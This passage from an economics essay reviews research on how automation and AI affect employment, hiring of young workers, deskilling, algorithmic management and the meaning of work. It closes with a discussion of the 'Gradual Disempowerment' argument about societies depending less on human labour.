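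Autor's third reason is that new kinds of work appear. Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured this in *New Frontiers* (2024), using the lists of job titles that the Census Bureau updates each decade from people's responses. About 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles that did not exist in 1940, such as mental-health counsellor, conference planner and wind turbine technician. Some of these may be new names for old work. But when the researchers matched patents to occupations, they found new titles appeared more often where inventions extended what workers could do, but not where inventions replaced their tasks.

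Their results are less comforting for the years since 1980. Before then, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Afterwards it was mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Automation also began to reduce demand for labour more strongly, while the inventions that helped workers did not become more helpful.

Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect of automation on a job depends on which of its tasks the machine takes. When software took over the simple sums, accounting clerks were left with the harder problems. Their pay rose, but fewer people qualified for the work and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work, so more people qualified for the job, and employment rose while pay fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across American occupations over four decades.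 Job counts alone can therefore be misleading, because an occupation can grow as its pay falls.

### The task model and Seligman's arithmetic

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put these effects into one framework in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines, and examine how changes to the list affect the demand for labour.

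1. Displacement: a machine takes over a task, and the people who did it are no longer needed there.
2. The productivity effect: the product gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken.
3. Reinstatement: new tasks appear in which people are better than machines.

The sum is:

growth in labour demand ≈ productivity effect − displacement + reinstatement

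Labour demand here means the total wage bill, so a change can show up in pay as well as in the number of jobs.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, spread evenly over ten tasks, and each worker produces one unit. Machines take over two of the tasks.

| Step | Output | Workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Machines take two tasks | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Lower prices raise sales by 10 per cent | 110 | 88 | 1.25 |
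| A new service employs 12 people and adds 12 units | 122 | 100 | 1.22 |

Seligman's arithmetic is correct in every row. But he would have stopped at the second row, where productivity has risen by 25 per cent, and concluded that output must grow by 25 per cent to restore the lost jobs. Yet everyone in the example is working after output grows by only 22 per cent. He treated the growth of output and productivity as separate, but automation affects both, and new tasks then change both again.

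The outcomes in the last two rows are not guaranteed. If the machines are barely cheaper than the workers they replace, sales might rise by only 2 per cent, leaving fewer than 82 people at work and 18 or so for new tasks to absorb. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and give the self-service checkout as an example. They worry more about mediocre machines than brilliant ones, which is nearly the reverse of Seligman's fear. The numerical example also illustrates Leontief's concern with income. If wages stay at one unit, workers as a group earn 100 out of 122 units at the end, having earned everything at the start.

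Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 per cent. Without observing tasks directly, they inferred these figures from changes in labour's share of each industry's income, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of machines. Anything else that shifted income towards owners could therefore be mistaken for automation.

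By their figures, the task changes reduced demand for labour by about a third of a percentage point a year more after 1987 than before. The productivity effect weakened by more than twice as much, from about 2.4 to 1.5 per cent a year. Seligman expected productivity to grow too fast for workers' good, but its slow growth seems to have hurt them more than the task changes did.

*Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the same economists, gave more direct evidence by comparing 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some areas specialised in industries, such as car-making, that were also adopting robots quickly in Europe, so local American conditions probably did not cause the differences in adoption. One additional robot per thousand workers lowered the national share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. That implies roughly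 400,000 lost jobs over seventeen years, as many as would be lost in ten weeks at the estimated rate of 40,000 a week that Seligman repeated in *Dissent*.

Germany installed many more robots per worker, but *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, found that new service jobs made up for the jobs lost in manufacturing. Factories mostly kept their workers and hired fewer young people.

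### Acemoglu's forecast of 2024

Acemoglu applied the task framework to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which sceptics quoted widely. He started from a figure of about 20 per cent for the share of work that AI could affect, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within ten years. He put the average cost saving on those tasks at a little over 14 per cent. Multiplying the three gives a rise in productivity of about 0.66 per cent over the decade.

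That forecast is now out of date. Its 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision, its estimate of savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and AI has improved greatly since. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a rise in scores on software engineering tests from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. If firms could profitably automate half of the affected work and save 30 per cent on it, Acemoglu's formula would give 3 per cent, nearly five times his estimate, excluding any gains from new products or discoveries.

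His more recent work focuses less on the size of the gain. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson argue that the most reliable way for AI to help workers is to create new tasks for them, which is the same idea as reinstatement.

### Hiring, layoffs and total employment since ChatGPT

Employment in an occupation can weaken because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave or lose their jobs, and either can happen while national employment keeps growing. The evidence since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is strongest on hiring, particularly of young people.

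Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. This measure does not forecast job loss. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

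The details are fairly consistent with AI as the cause. Using records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, the researchers separated occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and programmers, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

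But there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of it. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees. When the researchers allow for education, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller gap narrowly fails the usual test of statistical significance. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also report in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their results, that with better data, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. They call the findings descriptive.

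France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (2026), a post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, covered more than 1,500 occupations and found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Among people aged 21 to 29, these hires fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap narrows with age. A headline in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year. That figure counts contracts that firms did not sign, and some of the young people affected will have found temporary work or a job in another occupation.

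Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 3.2 to 3.0 per cent in the jobs that AI could most easily take over, and from 4.0 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed to American tariffs, changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. The hiring rate in coding jobs also fell, from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had exceeded 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

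The Bank of Canada reached a less reassuring result with the same survey. Unemployment risk had risen in highly exposed occupations, mostly because it had become harder, relative to other occupations, for unemployed people to find work in them. But the bank dates the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have started it.

Layoffs have contributed much less. In the ADP records, young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and this likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. French contract terminations also declined, and Statistics Canada found no broad increase in job separations. Some employers, mainly in finance and computing, have cited AI as the reason for dismissals. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a review by the French Treasury, warns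 that AI is sometimes a cover for other motives. Resnikoff makes the same accusation about 1950s automation.

Total employment has not fallen. In the ADP sample it grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These growth rates are slightly overstated because the sample contains only firms that survived. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment has little effect on the total. French firms that reported heavy use of AI employed about as many people as comparable firms.

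If AI is responsible for part of the fall in hiring, it mainly harms newcomers, whom Seligman complained that union agreements on automation never protected. Because the graduates of 2026 have not yet been hired, a firm that stops recruiting owes them no notice or severance pay.

Overseas call-centre jobs had held up as of May 2026, even though they seem an obvious target for chatbots. In Fortune (2026), Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested that AI translation makes it easier to hire people in other countries. This is a productivity effect, similar to the one on eBay, where automatic translation had raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. Others thought call centres would survive because of AI's weaknesses, but that reason holds only until the technology improves.

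### If AI can do the new tasks too

All three of Autor's reasons depend on people being better or cheaper than machines at some tasks. Cash machines helped tellers because the machines could not sell loans. Extra spending creates jobs if people do the extra work. New job titles employ people because somebody has to do a task before anyone knows how to automate it, and automation has so far been slow to follow. An AI system that could learn a new task as quickly as a person, and do it for less money, would weaken all three reasons. In the numerical example, machines rather than people would produce the twelve units of new service.

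Simon's argument from comparative advantage implies that people will still have work as long as computing power is scarce. Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), a theoretical chapter, extends this argument to an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. People may still have jobs in that economy, but their wages move towards the cost of the computing power that would do the same work, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero as the supply of computers grows. If computing becomes very cheap, that wage could be too low to live on, like the value of a horse's work in Leontief's fable.

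Customers may still prefer people for some services, and the law may require people for others. A country could also share the income from the machines, which Leontief thought voters would insist on. None of these would restore Autor's mechanism, in which employers raise pay because they need what workers can do.

The employment figures up to mid-2026 are not consistent with AI already taking over new tasks as fast as they appear. If it were, employment of experienced workers should be falling too, but in the ADP sample, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had grown by about 10 per cent since November 2022.

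## Skill, control and meaning in work with AI

Most experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI still had jobs in mid-2026, but Seligman's complaint about the quality of work could apply to them too. He objected to workers losing what researchers now call agency, the ability to decide how work is done, including the skill to do or judge it unaided. Stabile compares Seligman's view to the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, because Seligman judged both unions and machines by whether they helped workers develop.

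Seligman's objection contains three claims that researchers can test: people who work with the new machines lose skill, lose control over how they work, and find less meaning in their work. Each can be true without the others. For example, a doctor may not mind losing a skill, and a driver may resent taking orders from an app even without losing any skill.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

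Seligman was concerned with the redesign of jobs, but most of the recent research is about people's skills, which can fade without practice or fail to develop.

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error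 from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking and adjusted only for patients' age and sex.

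The examinations with the software switched on give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a smaller share than they had found without the software a few months earlier. The difference may be chance. But if the software helps at all, lost skill alone cannot easily explain why doctors using it did worse than before. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain the fall both with and without the software.

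A Norwegian trial was more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Their remaining gain almost vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last period. The trial found no clear sign that the doctors had learned from the software or become worse for using it.

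Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the lapse in Poland may have been a temporary loss of attention. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

Beginners have more to lose, because they may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a chatbot that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026), a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The chatbot group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to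 be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the chatbot had made more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill. It matters for agency because people need it to check what an AI has written.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the chatbot users and sorted them by how they had used it.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average minutes | Quiz score (per cent) |
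|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |

These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own methods, so keener programmers may have asked more questions and learned more. The experiment as a whole was randomized, but it tested people straight after the tasks, on a package they might never use again. They were also paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn the package than someone who would need it the following week.

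Other experiments also found that the effect on skill depended on how people used AI, though the average effects differed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week. The people who benefited were mainly those who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

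The best evidence that people can learn from AI on the job comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a business software company as it gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 per cent more. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' who didn't. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

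When the tool broke down without warning, as it sometimes did, support agents still worked faster than they had before they started using it, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains. The programmers who delegated everything had nearly the opposite result. One likely reason is that support agents get frequent practice. They read a suggestion, decide whether to send it, see how the customer reacts, and repeat the process a few minutes later. However, this was one company with an early tool, and solving customers' problems quickly does not prove that agents understand them better.

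The customer-support tool learned the best agents' habits and passed them on to everyone else. Employers did something similar when they moved the knowledge of Seligman's machinists into coded instructions. Novices benefit, but the experts' skills become less scarce, and Autor and Thompson's work on expertise suggests that pay can fall when more people can do a job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on wages, so they could not tell who received the gains. They found that the best agents followed the tool's suggestions more over time, even though this made their work slightly worse. If experts stop working out their own answers, later versions of the tool will have fewer expert answers to train on.

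### Who decides how the work is done

A skilled worker is able to decide how to do a job, but an employer or a machine may still make the decisions. To find out how much workers want AI to take over, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 people in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. They also asked 52 AI specialists what AI could do. Both groups used a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

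- H1: AI does the whole task alone.
- H2: AI needs a little human input to do the task best.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: AI cannot function unless a person is involved throughout.

Asked separately about full automation, workers on balance favoured it for 46.1 per cent of tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1 per cent, and some workers said they would let AI organise their projects but not create anything. People who want to hand over routine tasks and keep the skilled work have an idea of good work close to Seligman's.

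For 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues treat these answers as what workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration a task would need to turn out well. Someone can think that an AI needs watching without wanting to do the watching. Among workers who expressed worries about AI, 45 per cent did not trust it to be accurate or reliable, while 23 per cent feared for their jobs. Some of the disagreement with the specialists may therefore disappear as AI improves.

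The scale also measures involvement, which differs from control. A warehouse worker who follows a program's directions to each shelf is essential to the job but decides almost nothing about it.

Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic management, in which software assigns, times or judges work in place of a human manager. Anna Milanez and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries for the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). About 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 40 per cent of the Japanese firms. Managers generally thought the tools improved their decisions, but some could not follow the software's logic or tell who was accountable for it. The survey is poor evidence of how the tools affect workers, because managers answered the questions.

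Resnikoff, the historian who doubted that 1950s automation had abolished much work, thinks AI mainly helps employers make work worse. In New Labor Forum's *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, he writes that digital platforms are "very effective bosses" but not very good workers. Amazon uses algorithms to push its warehouse staff, and ride-hailing apps use them to hurry drivers. He expects employers to break up skilled office jobs too. A film studio could replace a screenwriter with one person who prompts a chatbot and another who polishes the script, and pay both less.

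Some of his examples involve no automation. By his account, Amazon's shops without checkouts depended on workers in India who watched video of the customers and drew up their bills. French supermarkets advertised an AI that caught shoplifters, but people in Madagascar were watching the cameras for 90 to 100 euros a month. Seligman's shop without cashiers had in a sense arrived, but lower-paid workers abroad were doing the cashiers' work.

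Resnikoff's essay underrates the technology. He calls AI a story about technology and did not think chatbots could replace writers, but AI can now do far more work by itself than it could then. He also cites the customer-support study as an example of systems that make people work faster or deskill their jobs. Yet newer support agents at that company became less likely to quit, which one would not expect from a simple speed-up. His point about bosses still holds, since a more capable AI can also supervise people more closely.

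Resnikoff concludes that workers should be able to refuse a new machine without being treated as enemies of progress. American unions have seldom won that right. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 hoping to keep language models out of its members' work entirely, but settled for protection of their credits and pay. These protections help keep the losses from falling on writers, but they leave studios considerable freedom to change the work itself.

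### Meaning and motivation

There is better evidence on how robots affect the meaning of work than on how AI does. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries with data on robots in 14 industries. They used a statistical method intended to separate the effect of robots from other differences between industries. They found that doubling the number of robots per worker reduced people's sense that their work was meaningful by 0.9 per cent and their sense of autonomy by 1 per cent.

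Both effects are in the direction Seligman predicted, but they are small. The number of robots in the average industry grew by 389 per cent between 2005 and 2020. If the effects scale at the same rate, that growth implies a fall of about 3.5 per cent in meaning and 4 per cent in autonomy. The estimates are based on the number of robots in each industry, so some of the people surveyed may never have worked near one.

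Only workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, and working with a computer offset the loss completely. Nikolova and colleagues take this to mean that people keep their autonomy when they are in charge of a machine. Blauner's contented chemical operators and Seligman's unhappy office clerks differed in much the same way. The loss of meaning hardly depended on what tasks people did. Nikolova and colleagues also cite Gorny and Woodard, who found that people in automatable jobs were less satisfied because the work was monotonous and meant little to them, rather than because they feared replacement. Many of those jobs were probably monotonous before there was any prospect of automating them.

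Whether people are in charge of the chatbots they work with depends on how they use them. Studies of these users' motivation have had mixed results. In an experiment of 117 people by Fan and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT improved participants' essays and had no detectable effect on their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the work for its own sake. But ChatGPT users checked their own work less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". In online experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025), people who used a chatbot for one task and then did another alone were less motivated and more bored in the second task.

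The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment enjoyed the tasks about equally with or without AI, although those without it felt they had learned more. This gives less reason to expect that workers will notice and resist deskilling, because people can miss a chance to learn and still enjoy the work.

When customer-support agents used AI, customers wrote to them more politely and asked for a supervisor less often, which may help explain why fewer new agents left. Seligman would probably have replied that a pleasant job can still be alienating. He cared about whether workers shape what they make, and none of these studies followed AI users long enough to find out whether they still feel they have that influence.

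### Power without labour

Seligman noticed in the Gulf Oil strike that workers lose bargaining power when supervisors can run the refinery without them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition will push these institutions to rely less on people, and they will then have less reason to respond to them.

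The process can happen without a rebellion by machines or any single bad decision, and it can spread from one institution to another. A profitable company with few employees can spend some of its profits on lobbying, and a government that taxes that company instead of wages depends less on the public's goodwill. Seligman's refinery workers could at least appeal to the government for help, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, people might lose their influence over employers and governments at the same time.

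The main objection is that labour is not people's only source of influence. Pensioners cannot strike, but they vote, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. Leontief's argument also relied on people's power to vote. People could also own shares in the companies that use AI, and if AI systems reliably follow instructions, citizens could use AI to monitor officials and organise against them.

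But pensioners vote in countries whose governments also need workers and taxpayers, so their success does not show how much influence votes would have in a country that needed neither. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, and many of them are autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work.
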